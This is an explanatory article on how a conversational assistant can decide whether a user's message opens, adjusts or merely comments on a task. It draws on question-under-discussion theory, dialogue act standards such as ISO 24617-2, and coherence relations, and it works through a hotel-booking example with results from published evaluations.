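| 1 | Looks for an open question that the words answer | There is none |
| 2 | Looks for a matching question in its current plan | The plan is empty |
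| 3 | Searches its stored plans for one with a matching question | It adopts the flight plan |
| 4 | Moves the question about the means of travel onto the stack | "By plane" becomes a shared fact |
| 5 | Does the same with the question about the destination | "To Paris" becomes a shared fact |
| 6 | Goes on to the next question | It asks where the user is leaving from |

When a message fits the plans for several tasks, it is sensible to ask which task the user wants. For example, if a user says only "Lisa's home number", the phone-book system asks whether to call it, change it or search for it.

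The method depends on matching answers to questions accurately. In the 2000 version, any city name counted as a relevant answer to "Where do you want to go?" That works for "flights to Paris", but it would also count "Porto" in turn 5, where the user asks about the train to Porto and may not want to change the destination.

Someone also has to write the plans, and Maraev, Berman and Larsson (2025) propose that a language model draft them in advance, while fixed rules run the conversation. Their paper, *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs*, rebuilds the basic system from the thesis and illustrates the proposal with a small scheduling system, but leaves evaluation for later.

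### Returning to an interrupted task

Ljunglöf and Larsson also show what should happen when a user interrupts one task with another. A user asks to change Lisa's number, and the system asks which of her two numbers to change. The user replies, "Check my messages." The system reads out a message, says it is going back to changing an entry, and repeats its question. It doesn't ask for Lisa's name or the new number again, because the user has already supplied both.

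In March 2017, Larsson tested whether commercial products could do this (*User-initiated Sub-dialogues in State-of-the-art Dialogue Systems*, 2017). He let each system ask a question, then replied with a question or request of his own. People often reply to questions this way. By one rough estimate, more than 20 per cent of the responses to questions in the British National Corpus are themselves questions. Some of his interruptions stayed within the same application and others moved to a different one.

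| System | Switched within an application | Switched between applications | Returned afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | Yes | Yes | No |
| API.AI | Yes | No | No |
| Houndify | Not tested | No | Not applicable |
| Cortana | No | No | Not applicable |
| Alexa | Yes | Partly | No |

When Larsson told Siri to make a call, it asked whom to call. He asked whether he had any missed calls, and Siri said no. He said "Okay", and Siri said nothing more, leaving his original request unfinished. Cortana didn't answer his question at all. When he asked for the time while it was setting an alarm, it asked again when the alarm should go off.

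This test was small and used different applications for different systems, and the products have changed since. Larsson also co-founded and co-owns Talkamatic, whose dialogue manager, he writes, handles these cases. Still, the dialogues he prints clearly show the failures.

He also points out that going back to a topic isn't always right, because some people change the subject to get away from it. He leaves open how a system could tell whether an interruption ends a topic or only suspends it.

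### Comparing proposals

A user choosing a hotel may want to consider several before settling on one. *Issues Under Negotiation* (Larsson, 2002) describes a record that pairs an issue, such as "Which flight does the user want?", with a set of possible answers. Suppose the system offers flights at 7:45 and 12:00. The user asks which airline operates the later flight, hears the answer and takes the earlier one. Asking about the 12:00 flight neither selects it nor rules out the 7:45 one.

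Larsson distinguishes accepting something as a proposal from accepting it as the solution. After "Maybe Sintra instead?", the user and the assistant can both accept that Sintra is a possibility while Lisbon remains the requirement. Who may choose also matters. Two people furnishing a house together both have to agree, but a customer can pick a flight alone. Likewise, the user can settle the matter by saying "No, keep Lisbon", without the assistant's consent.

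He also separates systems that let the user change one detail of a proposal from those that also keep earlier proposals. Only the second kind lets the user go back to a hotel they saw ten minutes ago.

Talkamatic has since built part of this into its product. *Towards Negotiative Dialogue for the Talkamatic Dialogue Manager* (Larsson, Berman and Hjelm, 2024) describes the system, which is based on text chats between pairs of people, one of whom played a directory service. A user can ask for Anna Andersson's number, learn that three people match and ask, "How old are they?" The system gives all three ages, says it is returning to the phone number and asks whether the user knows the street. The user instead says that Anna is probably 42, which identifies one person.

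The question about age doesn't change the search. The user narrows the search only with the later remark, which uses the answer. After receiving the number, the user asks for the 31-year-old's too, just in case, and the system revises the search. These are examples of what a development version could do, and the developers say they collected data on a "micro-scale". The examples don't show how often the system would cope with ordinary users.

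### Choosing between open questions

With several questions open, a short reply may fit more than one. Such fragments make up about 10 per cent of the utterances in dialogue transcripts from the British National Corpus, according to research that Dragone (2015), in *Non-Sentential Utterances in Dialogue*, cites. Instead of always choosing the newest question, Dragone gives each one a probability that depends on its position. If the questions are numbered from 1 (the oldest) to *n* (the newest), the probability that a fragment addresses question *i* is proportional to e^(*i* − *n*). To make the probabilities add up to 1, divide by their total:

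P(*i*) = e^(*i* − *n*) / (e^(1 − *n*) + … + e^(*n* − *n*))

For three questions, ordered from oldest to newest, the values before division are e⁻² ≈ 0.135, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁰ = 1, which total 1.503. Dividing each value by the total gives probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Each question is about 2.7 times as likely as the one before it.

The assistant should combine these starting values with the words of the message. Suppose it has asked how many guests are coming, then how many rooms they need, then which part of Lisbon they prefer. The user writes "Two." That can't be a part of Lisbon, so the question with the highest starting value is ruled out. If the word fits the other two questions equally well, the probabilities become 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.09) ≈ 0.73 for rooms and 0.27 for guests. That is enough for the assistant to show some options, but it should check with the user before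 paying for two rooms.

The factor of 2.7 is a modelling choice, and the right value may well differ between speech and typed chat, where users can scroll up and answer an old question.

### A procedure for open, adjust and comment

Taken together, these theories imply a procedure for deciding what a message does to the task state:

1. Before interpreting the message, list the current tasks, their requirements, the open questions and any proposals still under consideration.
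2. If the message makes several moves, take them in order.
3. For each move, find the questions it could ask or answer and the goals it could propose. Include questions that the user has already answered, since the user may be changing an answer. Weigh the candidates by how recent they are and how well the words fit.
4. Work out how the task state would differ if both sides accepted the move.
5. Compare the task state before the first move with the state after the last. If the assistant has gained a goal that belongs to no current task and will outlast its reply, the message opens a task. If a current task has gained, lost or changed a requirement, has lost a candidate or has ended, the message adjusts that task. If nothing has changed, the message is a comment.
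6. If the plausible interpretations give different results, look for a response that suits all of them. Otherwise, weigh the harm of acting wrongly against the harm of holding off, or ask the user.

Afterwards, the assistant should go back to any unfinished task, or at least mention that it is still open. The hotel conversation gives these results:

| Turn | Question or goal | Change to the task state | Result |
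|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Find me a hotel in Lisbon…" | A new goal | A search with a city, dates and a price limit | Open |
| 2. "Is breakfast included?" | What does this hotel offer? | None | Comment |
| 3. "Actually, make it three nights." | How long is the stay? | Two nights become three | Adjust |
| 4. "That one looks a bit dated." | Will this hotel do? Or: what is it like? | The hotel is out, or none | Adjust or comment |
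| 5. "What does the train to Porto cost?" | What is the fare, and why does the user want to know? | A second journey to plan, or none | Open or comment |
| 6. "Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon." | Which town? | None by the end | Comment |

Turn 2 now has a single answer. The user may be thinking of requiring breakfast but hasn't done so yet, just as the caller who asked about ages hadn't yet chosen a person. If the hotel serves no breakfast and the user then writes "Next, please", that later message is the adjustment.

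Turn 3 shows why the procedure has to include questions that the user has already answered. GoDiS searches its plan for unasked questions, but the length of the stay is no longer among them because the dates in turn 1 settled it. Turn 3 is clearly an adjustment, even though it leaves the new dates open.

In turn 6, the order of the moves matters. An assistant that acted on the first sentence alone would start searching in Sintra. An assistant can avoid this by comparing the task state before and after the whole message.

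The procedure gives no single answer for turn 4 because the same proposal raises both questions, so neither is more recent. Like "It's cloudy", the remark also doesn't give a definite answer. And if the user is refusing, it's unclear whether the assistant should drop only this hotel or look only for modern ones from now on. The assistant can avoid much of this problem by showing a newer hotel while keeping the first one available.

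At turn 5, the assistant knows what the user is asking, but nothing in the common ground settles whether they are planning a second journey or just curious. Larsson's approach complicates this further, because GoDiS uses the same kind of plan to answer a question as to perform an action. To find the fare, the assistant may need to ask for a date and a class of travel, so even a question asked out of curiosity looks like a small task. Under the procedure, the turn still counts as a comment if the assistant has nothing left to do after giving the fare. Whether the user is curious or planning a second journey, the assistant can give the fare and mention that the Lisbon search is still open.

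## What do dialogue act labels reveal about a turn?

A person or program labels a dialogue act by picking from a fixed list of things that a turn, or part of one, can do. This is simpler than working out which unspoken question a turn addresses. If the list included "changes the current task", the assistant could learn most of what it needs to know from a correct label. The general-purpose lists have no such label, but they help identify turns that don't change the task.

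### From DAMSL to an international standard

DAMSL, which Mark Core and James Allen published in 1997, labels how an utterance responds to what came before separately from how it affects what comes next. Answering a question is a backward-looking function, and asking one is forward-looking because it invites a reply. DAMSL also labels whether an utterance concerns the task or the communication itself.

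Researchers adapted DAMSL to label Switchboard, a collection of two-person conversations on set topics, and later MRDA, a collection of 75 real meetings. *Do LLMs Understand Dialogues?*, by Qamar, Tong and Huang, uses versions with 43 labels for Switchboard and 50 for MRDA.

In 2012 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for labelling dialogue acts, ISO 24617-2, which grew out of a scheme called DIT++. *The ISO Standard for Dialogue Act Annotation, Second Edition* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2020) explains the changes in the current version, which ISO confirmed in May 2026.

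### Dimensions and functions

An ISO label has two main parts. The dimension is the kind of thing the act concerns, and the communicative function is what the speaker is doing. The first edition of the standard had nine dimensions, and the second added Contact Management.

| Dimension | What the act concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The underlying activity | "Find me a hotel in Lisbon." |
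| Auto-Feedback | How well the speaker heard or understood | "Did you say Tuesday?" |
| Allo-Feedback | How well the listener heard or understood | "No, Tuesday." |
| Turn Management | Who speaks next | "Let me finish." |
| Time Management | Time needed to continue | "Just a minute." |
| Own Communication Management | Editing one's own words | "Or no, wait…" |
| Partner Communication Management | Editing the other person's words | Supplying a word they can't find |
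| Discourse Structuring | The organisation of the conversation | "I have a question about something else." |
| Social Obligations Management | Greetings, thanks and apologies | "Thank you." |
| Contact Management | Whether the participants are in contact | "Are you still there?" |

Some functions, such as thanking, belong to a single dimension, while general-purpose functions, such as asking and informing, can occur in any dimension. *Guidelines for using ISO standard 24617-2* (Bunt, 2019) arranges the general-purpose functions in a tree. One branch covers giving and seeking information, and the other covers discussing actions through requests, suggestions, offers and promises. Annotators work down the tree to the most specific label that fits, and when unsure between two levels, they choose the more general one.

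The definitions depend on what the speaker assumes. *AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) sets out these assumptions for a language model that assigns the labels. Someone who makes a Request assumes the listener is able to act but leaves them free to refuse. Someone who gives an Instruct assumes the listener is both able and willing. Someone who makes a Suggestion believes the action is in the listener's interest.

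Annotators can also mark an act as uncertain or conditional, or record the speaker's feelings. For example, Bunt treats "Can you tell me what time it is?" as a conditional request, meaning roughly "Please tell me, if you can."

### Why one turn can carry several acts

Annotators label segments, not whole turns. A segment is the smallest stretch of speech or text that performs an act. In Bunt's example "Can you tell me what time the train to ehm… Viareggio leaves?", the "ehm" is a separate act of stalling, and the words on either side of it form a single request. An act can also extend over several turns. When someone asks a skier where in Colorado they have been, the skier gives a single answer over four turns, naming four resorts while the listener says "Yes" and "Really?" in between.

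A single segment can also have several functions. "Some coffee would be great, thanks" accepts an offer and shows that the speaker understood it. Bunt advises annotators not to mark functions that follow from others, because marking them would add a feedback label to almost every reply.

Ramnath and colleagues give an example from a chat with an assistant: "Okay thanks. And what are some typical forms required?" This message contains positive feedback, thanks and a question. An assistant that gave each message only one label might choose "thanks" and not answer the question.

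### Labelling the hotel conversation

These ISO labels fit the hotel conversation best, although an annotator could reasonably disagree with some of them:

| Turn | Dimension and function | Effect on the task state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Find me a hotel in Lisbon…" | Task: Request | Open |
| 2. "Is breakfast included?" | Task: Propositional Question | Comment |
| 3. "Actually, make it three nights." | Task: Request | Adjust |
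| 4. "That one looks a bit dated." | Task: Inform or Decline Suggestion | Adjust or comment |
| 5. "What does the train to Porto cost?" | Task: Set Question | Open or comment |
| 6. "Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon." | Task: Suggestion; Own Communication Management: Retraction; Task: Request | Comment |

A Propositional Question asks whether something is true, and a Set Question asks which members of a set have some property, such as which price is the fare. Turns 1 and 3 could also be Instructs, since people tend to assume an assistant will do as they ask.

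Turn 4 is an Inform if the user is only describing the hotel, and a Decline Suggestion if the user is turning it down. The two labels are on different branches of the tree, so the rule about choosing the more general one doesn't help. Bunt allows annotators to read ahead when they want the most accurate labels. If the user's next message were "Show me another", they would choose Decline Suggestion, but an assistant has to respond before it sees that message.

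Turn 6 fits the scheme less neatly. "Maybe Sintra instead?" is only loosely a Suggestion, because moving to Sintra would be in the user's interest, not the assistant's. "No" fits Retraction well enough, since a Retraction withdraws something the speaker has just said in the same turn. If the user dropped Sintra in a separate message, that label would no longer apply, and "Keep Lisbon" would be a Request, like turn 3.

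### What the labels settle

If a message contains only thanks, greetings, requests for a moment's pause or signs that the user has understood, the assistant can leave the task as it is. The dimension is often more useful than the function for recognizing such messages. Bunt gives "I'm extremely grateful for your help" the general-purpose function Inform but places it in the Social Obligations Management dimension. An assistant that looked only at the function might search the sentence for a new requirement.

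The assistant needs to interpret "OK" based on what came before it. After "The hotel is near the river", it probably means the user has understood. After "Shall I book it?", "OK" accepts an offer, and the assistant should make the booking. The standard records this difference by linking an acceptance to the earlier offer.

Feedback can also show that the assistant has misunderstood the task. If the user asked for Tuesday but the assistant recorded Thursday, the user's reply "No, Tuesday" is Allo-Feedback, because it concerns what the assistant understood. The user's requirement hasn't changed, but the assistant must correct its record.

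### What "request" leaves out

Turns 1 and 3 have the same label, although turn 1 opens a task and turn 3 changes it. None of the standard's labels for corrections fits turn 3. A speaker uses a Correction to tell listeners that something they believe is wrong, but before turn 3 the assistant was right to believe that the user wanted two nights. A Self-Correction has to occur in the same turn as the words it corrects, and the user gave the original dates two messages earlier.

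The standard links an answer to its question and an acceptance to its offer, but it has no similar link from a changed request to the original. Annotators can add rhetorical relations between acts, but the standard doesn't prescribe a particular list of them.

An Inform can change a task too. Bunt and colleagues label "I'd like to leave around ten in the morning" as an Inform and attach its content, a departure time of 10:00. With the content attached, a program could detect that turn 3 gives a new length of stay when the record already contains one. In the theory behind the standard, a complete dialogue act updates the participants' information, and the update depends on both the act's function and its content, so a function label alone leaves out information the assistant needs.

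Developers can add their own functions. In a negotiation, for example, they might treat bids and counter-bids as special kinds of offer, as Bunt and colleagues suggest. They could also divide Request into requests that open a task and requests that amend one. DAMSL has a dimension for talk about the task itself, such as "I think we're done". ISO considered this dimension but didn't make it standard. It would be useful for an assistant, because a remark like this can end a task.

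### Labels designed for AI assistants

Schemes designed for assistants make some of these distinctions directly. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) study programs that simulate users so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. To compare simulated users with real ones, they have a language model give each user turn one of ten labels, based on that turn and up to eight earlier ones.

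| Label | What the user does | Likely effect on the task state |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request | Makes the opening request | Open |
| Switch task | Moves to a different task | Open, or return to an earlier task |
| Add subtask | Adds further work | Adjust |
| Refine | Asks to change work that basically functions | Adjust |
| Report bug | Reports broken or incorrect work | Adjust |
| Provide info | Supplies information or answers a question | Usually adjust |
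| Clarify | Asks the assistant a question | Comment |
| Proceed | Acknowledges, or asks the assistant to continue | Usually comment |
| Meta or social | Makes a social or conversational remark | Comment |
| Other | Anything else | Any |

Two messages from real users in the study show the advantage of this scheme. A user whose earlier task was a music app wrote, in translation, "make an app I can use to make free calls". Another, who was having an image designed, wrote "please remove these stars from it". The ISO standard would label both messages Requests, but this scheme would label the first Switch task and the second Refine.

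Unlike Wang and colleagues' scheme, this one also has a label that fits turn 2, Clarify. Turn 4 could still be either Refine or just a remark, and turn 5 could be either Switch task or Clarify. Because the scheme allows only one label per turn, it can't fully describe turn 6. Refine would suggest a change that the user has already withdrawn, and Proceed would leave out the user's mention of Sintra.

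These labels also don't reliably show whether the user is satisfied. When Zhou and colleagues measure how users react to an assistant's errors, they count Refine and Switch task as negative reactions. Turn 3 would then count as a negative reaction, although the user only wants to stay longer.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the mix of labels reveals faults they had deliberately introduced into simulated users. They repeatedly sampled 100 conversations and checked whether the normal or the faulty simulations had a mix closer to that of real users. The normal simulations were closer in every sample when the faulty users approved broken work or stated all their requirements at the start. But they were closer in only 30 per cent of samples when the faulty users pursued a different goal from the real users, and in 49 per cent when the faulty users had lost their list of requirements.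 The labels can therefore describe how people pursue a task without showing that what they want has changed.

### How well models assign the labels

In a 2025 comparison, Qamar and colleagues tested small models trained on labelled examples from each collection (fine-tuning). They also tested larger general-purpose models, giving the open ones and GPT-3.5 definitions of the labels and four examples. All scores below are percentages.

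| Model | Switchboard accuracy | Switchboard F1 | MRDA accuracy | MRDA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker graph (fine-tuned) | 80.9 | 58.8 | 66.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base (fine-tuned) | 72.2 | 46.7 | 64.2 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (prompted) | 40.0 | 19.6 | 31.3 | 19.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (prompted) | 31.6 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4 (prompted) | Not reported | Not reported | 31.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4 with audio (prompted) | Not reported | Not reported | 41.8 | 28.3 |

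RoBERTa-base did far better than Llama despite being about 560 times smaller. Some of this gap may be because the fine-tuned models had many more examples to learn the annotators' labelling conventions from. Earlier models had passed 90 per cent accuracy with only five broad labels, so much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions.

Qamar and colleagues then tried simpler tasks. Llama classified utterances as backward-looking, forward-looking or neither with 58.4 per cent accuracy, while a program that followed a few rules about common short phrases reached 67.1 per cent. Llama identified only 45 per cent of the forward-looking utterances and tended to treat them as responses to something earlier. An assistant with the same tendency could mistake a new request for a reply.

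People did much better than GPT-4 on these tasks. Two untrained annotators labelled three meetings. On the direction of an utterance, their agreement with each other was 0.67 (Cohen's kappa), and their average agreement with labels derived from the expert annotations was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for GPT-4. At finding the earlier utterances that each utterance belonged to, people scored 0.52 and GPT-4 scored 0.03.

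Meetings with several speakers are harder to follow than a typed conversation with one user, and the models in this comparison are several generations old. The results are therefore more useful for identifying difficult distinctions than for judging current assistants.

Shorter lists of labels produced better scores. In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) prompted GPT-4o to label the system's replies in task-oriented conversations. It scored 0.745 with eleven labels based on the ISO standard and 0.771 with ten labels made for MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations about travel and local services. Random guessing scored 0.09 and 0.27, respectively. These are micro-F1 scores, which combine the decisions for all labels before calculating F1, so common labels count for more. The system's replies may also be easier to label than what users say.

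Wang and colleagues' 2026 program, which reached a kappa of 0.82 on users' turns, is a closer comparison for an assistant. But its test used different data and measures from the earlier ones, so newer models alone may not explain the better result.

### Do acts change when the task changes?

Ramnath and colleagues used GPT-4o to label dialogue acts in conversations where the user sent at least four messages. The user's act changed from one turn to the next about 73 per cent of the time, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 60 to 70 per cent. The researchers checked a sample of the labels and judged 84 per cent of them correct.

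These figures don't show how often users change what they want. Ramnath and colleagues count two turns as the same act only if all their labels match, so two questions about the same task count as different acts if the user says "thanks" before the second. Turns 1 and 3 of the hotel conversation would count as the same act if they were consecutive, even though the user's requirements changed between them.

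### Using acts to judge and choose replies

*AMULET* uses the labels to help a language model judge an assistant's replies. The model sees a conversation with two possible replies, labels the acts in both, and chooses the better one. It then repeats the task with the replies in the opposite order. Ramnath and colleagues count its choice as correct only if it picks the reply that the dataset marks as preferred both times. These are the percentages for GPT-4o:

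| Conversations | Pairs of replies with different acts | Accuracy without labels | Accuracy with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, test set | 77.2 | 55.7 | 59.8 |
| Anthropic, training set | 76.7 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Nectar | 59.3 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| WildFeedback | 36.3 | 75.1 | 72.7 |

The labels helped most where the two replies usually performed different acts, and reduced accuracy where they usually performed the same ones. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because an act label cannot show which reply is better when both answer the user's question.

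Ramnath and colleagues get higher scores by using a second judge whenever the first judge's choice changes with the order of the replies. The second judge compares the replies by principles such as relevance and clarity. On the Anthropic test set, this raised the share of correct choices from 59.8 to 62.6 per cent, but it also raised the share of consistently wrong choices from 24.3 to 28.3 per cent. Their accuracy measure already counts an inconsistent choice as a failure, so the second judge could not lower the score.

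Baidya and colleagues tested whether dialogue acts could help an assistant write its reply. They gave GPT-4o the start of real customer-support conversations and asked it to continue. The acts in its replies often differed from the human expert's, with a micro-F1 of 0.464. When they told it which acts the expert had used, another GPT-4o model rated its replies 22.4 per cent higher on average. An assistant talking to a real user would have no expert's reply to take the acts from, so it would have to work out whether to answer, ask a question or take an action.

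## What do coherence relations add?

The ISO labels for turn 3 left out its link to the original request. A coherence relation can supply that link because it holds between two utterances. "Make it three nights" is a correction only because the user had already asked for two.

### From trees to graphs

William Mann and Sandra Thompson set out Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) in 1988, mainly for texts by a single writer. An analyst divides the text into short units, usually clauses, and joins neighbouring units with relations such as background or concession. The analyst then joins the resulting groups until one tree covers the whole text. Most relations link a central part, the nucleus, to a less central one, the satellite. In "I need a quiet room because I sleep badly", "I need a quiet room" is the nucleus and "because I sleep badly" is the satellite.

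Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT), which Nicholas Asher and Alex Lascarides presented in a 2003 book, also covers conversations between several people. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) explains its three kinds of unit. An elementary discourse unit is a clause. An elementary event unit is a relevant action that isn't speech, such as placing a block in a computer game. An assistant's search or booking could count as one. A complex discourse unit groups smaller units so that a relation can apply to all of them together.

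The units and the relations between them form a graph, in which arrows run from earlier units to later ones. These are some of the relations, with examples from hotel searches:

| Relation | What the second unit does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | Gives more information about something in the first | "Find me a hotel." "Somewhere quiet." |
| Correction | Corrects part of the first | "From the 12th." "Sorry, I meant the 13th." |
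| Comment | Gives an opinion of the first | "It has a roof terrace." "How lovely." |
| Acknowledgement | Shows that the first speaker's aim has been accepted or achieved | "Look near the river." "Will do." |
| Question-answer pair | Answers the first | "Which floor?" "The third." |
| Contrast | Sets a similar but opposing point against the first | "It's cheap." "But it's noisy." |

### Where a new turn can attach

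In *Constructing QUD trees*, Riester explains the structure with a short story from Asher and Lascarides: Max had a lovely evening. He had a great meal. He ate salmon. He devoured cheese. He won a dancing competition.

The meal is part of the evening, so the second sentence elaborates on the first. Elaboration is a subordinating relation, which places the new unit below the old one. The cheese comes after the salmon, so those two units are linked by narration, a coordinating relation, which places them side by side.

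The right frontier consists of the latest unit and every unit above it. After "He devoured cheese", it contains the cheese, the meal and the evening, but no longer the salmon. The speaker can continue with any of those three. Once the speaker has moved on to the dancing competition, "It was a bit salty" would be a strange way to return to the salmon.

Under the right-frontier constraint, a new unit attaches somewhere on this frontier. *The Right Frontier in the QUD Framework* distinguishes a strong version, in which no other unit is available, from a weaker one, in which other units are only less available. In *Testing SDRT's Right Frontier*, Afantenos and Asher (2010) examined about 100 documents, each annotated twice by non-experts. The annotations followed the constraint about 95 per cent of the time, and Afantenos and Asher attribute the apparent exceptions to misplaced clicks and misunderstandings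 of the structure. A speaker can also return to a closed topic by saying so, as in "Let's go back to your first point."

### The graph of the hotel conversation

With plausible replies from the assistant filled in, the hotel conversation could have this graph:

| Unit | Attaches to | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: a hotel in Lisbon | Nothing | None |
| Assistant: "This one is near the river." | Turn 1 | Acknowledgement |
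| Turn 2: is breakfast included? | The hotel suggestion | Follow-up question |
| Assistant: "Yes." | Turn 2 | Question-answer pair |
| Turn 3: three nights | Turn 1 | Correction |
| Assistant: "It's free for all three." | Turn 3 | Acknowledgement |
| Turn 4: a bit dated | The assistant's last reply | Comment |
| Turn 5: the train to Porto | The corrected request, or nothing | Follow-up question, or none |
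| Turn 6: "Maybe Sintra instead?" | The corrected request | Alternation |
| Turn 6: "No, keep Lisbon." | "Maybe Sintra instead?" | Correction |

Turn 3 attaches to turn 1 rather than to the discussion of breakfast. The constraint allows this because everything since turn 1 is subordinate to it. The "corrected request" is a complex unit containing turns 1 and 3, since the user is now considering Sintra for three nights instead of two.

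Turn 4 is a problem for the strong version. If the assistant had answered turn 3 with only "Three nights, then", its hotel suggestion would no longer have been on the frontier. The user could still write "That one looks a bit dated", because the hotel would still be on the screen. The weaker version therefore seems a better fit for an assistant that displays its results.

*A Topicality-Driven QUD Model for Discourse Processing* (Fu, Nederhof and Ollagnier, 2025) offers a useful test for turn 5. The analyst inserts a sentence that closes the current topic and checks whether the next question still sounds natural. "Now I know which hotel to book. Is breakfast included?" sounds odd, so the breakfast question is part of choosing a hotel. "Now I know which hotel to book. What does the train to Porto cost?" sounds fine, so the train is a separate topic. The test doesn't show whether the user wants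 to plan a second journey.

### From relations to changes in the task

It is tempting to read the effect on the task state directly from the relation. Each of the obvious rules has exceptions:

| How the turn attaches | Expected effect | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | Adjust | "I'm going for my sister's wedding" adds information but no requirement. |
| Correction | Adjust | "No, keep Lisbon" leaves the search as it was. |
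| Comment | No change | "That one looks a bit dated" may rule out the hotel. |
| Acknowledgement | No change | "Great!" in reply to a hotel at 165 euros accepts a price over the limit. |
| No attachment | Open | "Sorry, that was the doorbell" starts no task. |

The graph itself can handle the second counterexample. Turn 3 corrects an active requirement, so it changes the task. "No, keep Lisbon" corrects a proposal that the assistant hasn't yet acted on, so the old requirement stands. To distinguish these cases, the assistant needs to know both the relation and the unit it connects the message to. For the wedding and the 165-euro hotel, it also has to compare the content of the message with its record of the requirements.

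The last rule also misses many new tasks. "Find me a restaurant near it" opens a task but attaches to the hotel through the word "it". Fu and colleagues call this an associated topic shift. In their example, two people are discussing Mary's holiday in Thailand when one starts talking about going there as a child. Only a non-associated shift, which has no connection to what came before, would fail to attach.

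Some theories require every unit to attach to something. In RST, for example, annotators must fit every unit into a tree. Fu and colleagues compare RST with the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of annotated news articles whose annotators could mark neighbouring sentences as unrelated. The Treebank annotators did this for a pair of sentences in which the first describes a company's sale of shares and the second describes its interests in cement and newsprint. The RST annotators treated the second sentence as an elaboration. An assistant that followed RST's rule could never detect a new task by noticing that a request didn't attach to the earlier conversation.

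### Can questions replace relations?

Many subordinating relations resemble answers to questions. An explanation answers "Why?", and an elaboration answers something like "What about it?" Riester argues that questions can replace these relations if the aim is only to describe the structure of a discourse. He also represents narration as a series of parallel answers about different times. The sentence about Max's meal answers what he did at one point in the evening, and the sentence about the dancing competition answers what he did at another.

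Hunter and Abrusán reject a one-to-one match between questions and relations. As Riester reports, they point out that different relations can correspond to the same question. They also note that a unit in an SDRT graph can have two incoming arrows, whereas an answer has only one question directly above it. The dancing competition, for example, is both part of the evening and the next event after the meal. They suggest that a QUD is the topic that holds a complex unit together. "Which hotel should we book?" could then cover the request, the suggestion and the exchange about breakfast, without a separate question for every arrow.

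*Integrating informational and intentional theories of discourse coherence* (2024) argues that a correspondence is possible after all. It determines the hierarchy by identifying which questions are subquestions of others, then defines each coherence relation by a small set of features.

Coherence relations capture contrast better than questions do. "It's dated, but it's cheap" suggests that the user may take the hotel, while "It's cheap, but it's dated" suggests the opposite. Both sentences give the same two answers to "What is it like?", so the question alone doesn't show which way the user is leaning. *Encoding Discourse Structure* (Shahmohammadi, Seemann and colleagues, 2023) compared RST and QUD analyses of 28 German blog posts and podcast extracts. The QUD trees often failed to show contrast and concession, and did not mark which parts were central. The RST trees sometimes missed changes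 of topic or speaker.

The two sets of trees grouped the units in similar ways, with a similarity score of 0.74 out of 1. This score probably overstates the similarity, because both analyses started from the same division into units and the score counts single units as matches.

Questions are better than coherence relations at showing which part of a sentence matters. Riester quotes a German news report that many patients die in hospital against their will. If the question is where patients die, the report means that many would have preferred to die at home. If the question is how patients die in hospital, it sounds like an accusation of murder. A coherence relation between this sentence and the one before it wouldn't necessarily separate the two readings.

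Riester also tries to stop analysts from inventing whichever unspoken question suits them. The utterance must be able to answer the question. The question should use only material that is already given or prominent, and as much of it as possible. For turn 4, these rules favour "What is that hotel like?" over "What do you think of the decor?", since nobody has mentioned the decor. But they don't settle whether the user is rejecting the hotel.

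He also denies that an unspoken question arises before the utterance that answers it. If he is right, the questions an assistant lists before interpreting a message are only predictions, and the assistant should be ready to drop them.

### How well people and programs find the relations

Much of the evidence comes from STAC, a collection of chats in which several players negotiate trades in an online version of the board game *The Settlers of Catan*. Even trained annotators often disagree about relations. *DraDDP* (2026), which covers conversations in video episodes, reports a kappa of 0.60 for relation types, compared with 0.58 for STAC. The DraDDP annotators began with a program's predictions, which may have made their labels more alike.

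A discourse parser is a program that builds the graph. It has to find the earlier unit to which each new one attaches and name the relation. Li and Carenini (2025), in *BeDiscovER*, tested language models on STAC and on the Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus (MSDC). In the Minecraft conversations, an "architect" types instructions and a "builder" carries them out, much as a user directs an assistant. These are F1 scores, in per cent:

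| Parser | STAC, link only | STAC, link and relation | MSDC, link only | MSDC, link and relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort (prompted) | 66.0 | 38.8 | 66.4 | 31.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (prompted) | 66.3 | 38.7 | 69.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3 (fine-tuned) | 77.5 | 60.7 | 88.3 | 79.5 |

The prompted models were much better at finding the link than at both finding it and naming the relation. This matters for turn 3, where an assistant that finds the link to turn 1 still has to recognise that the user is replacing the length of the stay.

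Tomisaki and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.5, on Japanese translations of MSDC and compared it with a fine-tuned Llama 3. They gave GPT-5.5 four complete conversations as examples. The table also gives the fine-tuned model's results on STAC in Japanese. The fine-tuned model's overall scores on the English originals were almost identical to its scores on the translations.

| Relation | MSDC, GPT-5.5 | MSDC, fine-tuned | STAC, fine-tuned |
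|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Elaboration | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Correction | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Comment | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| All relations, weighted by frequency | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Without examples, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.41 overall, so much of the difficulty may lie in learning how the annotators used the labels. The STAC figure for corrections is unreliable because the test set contains only 23 of them. On MSDC, which has 403, GPT-5.5 still scored lower on corrections than on elaborations.

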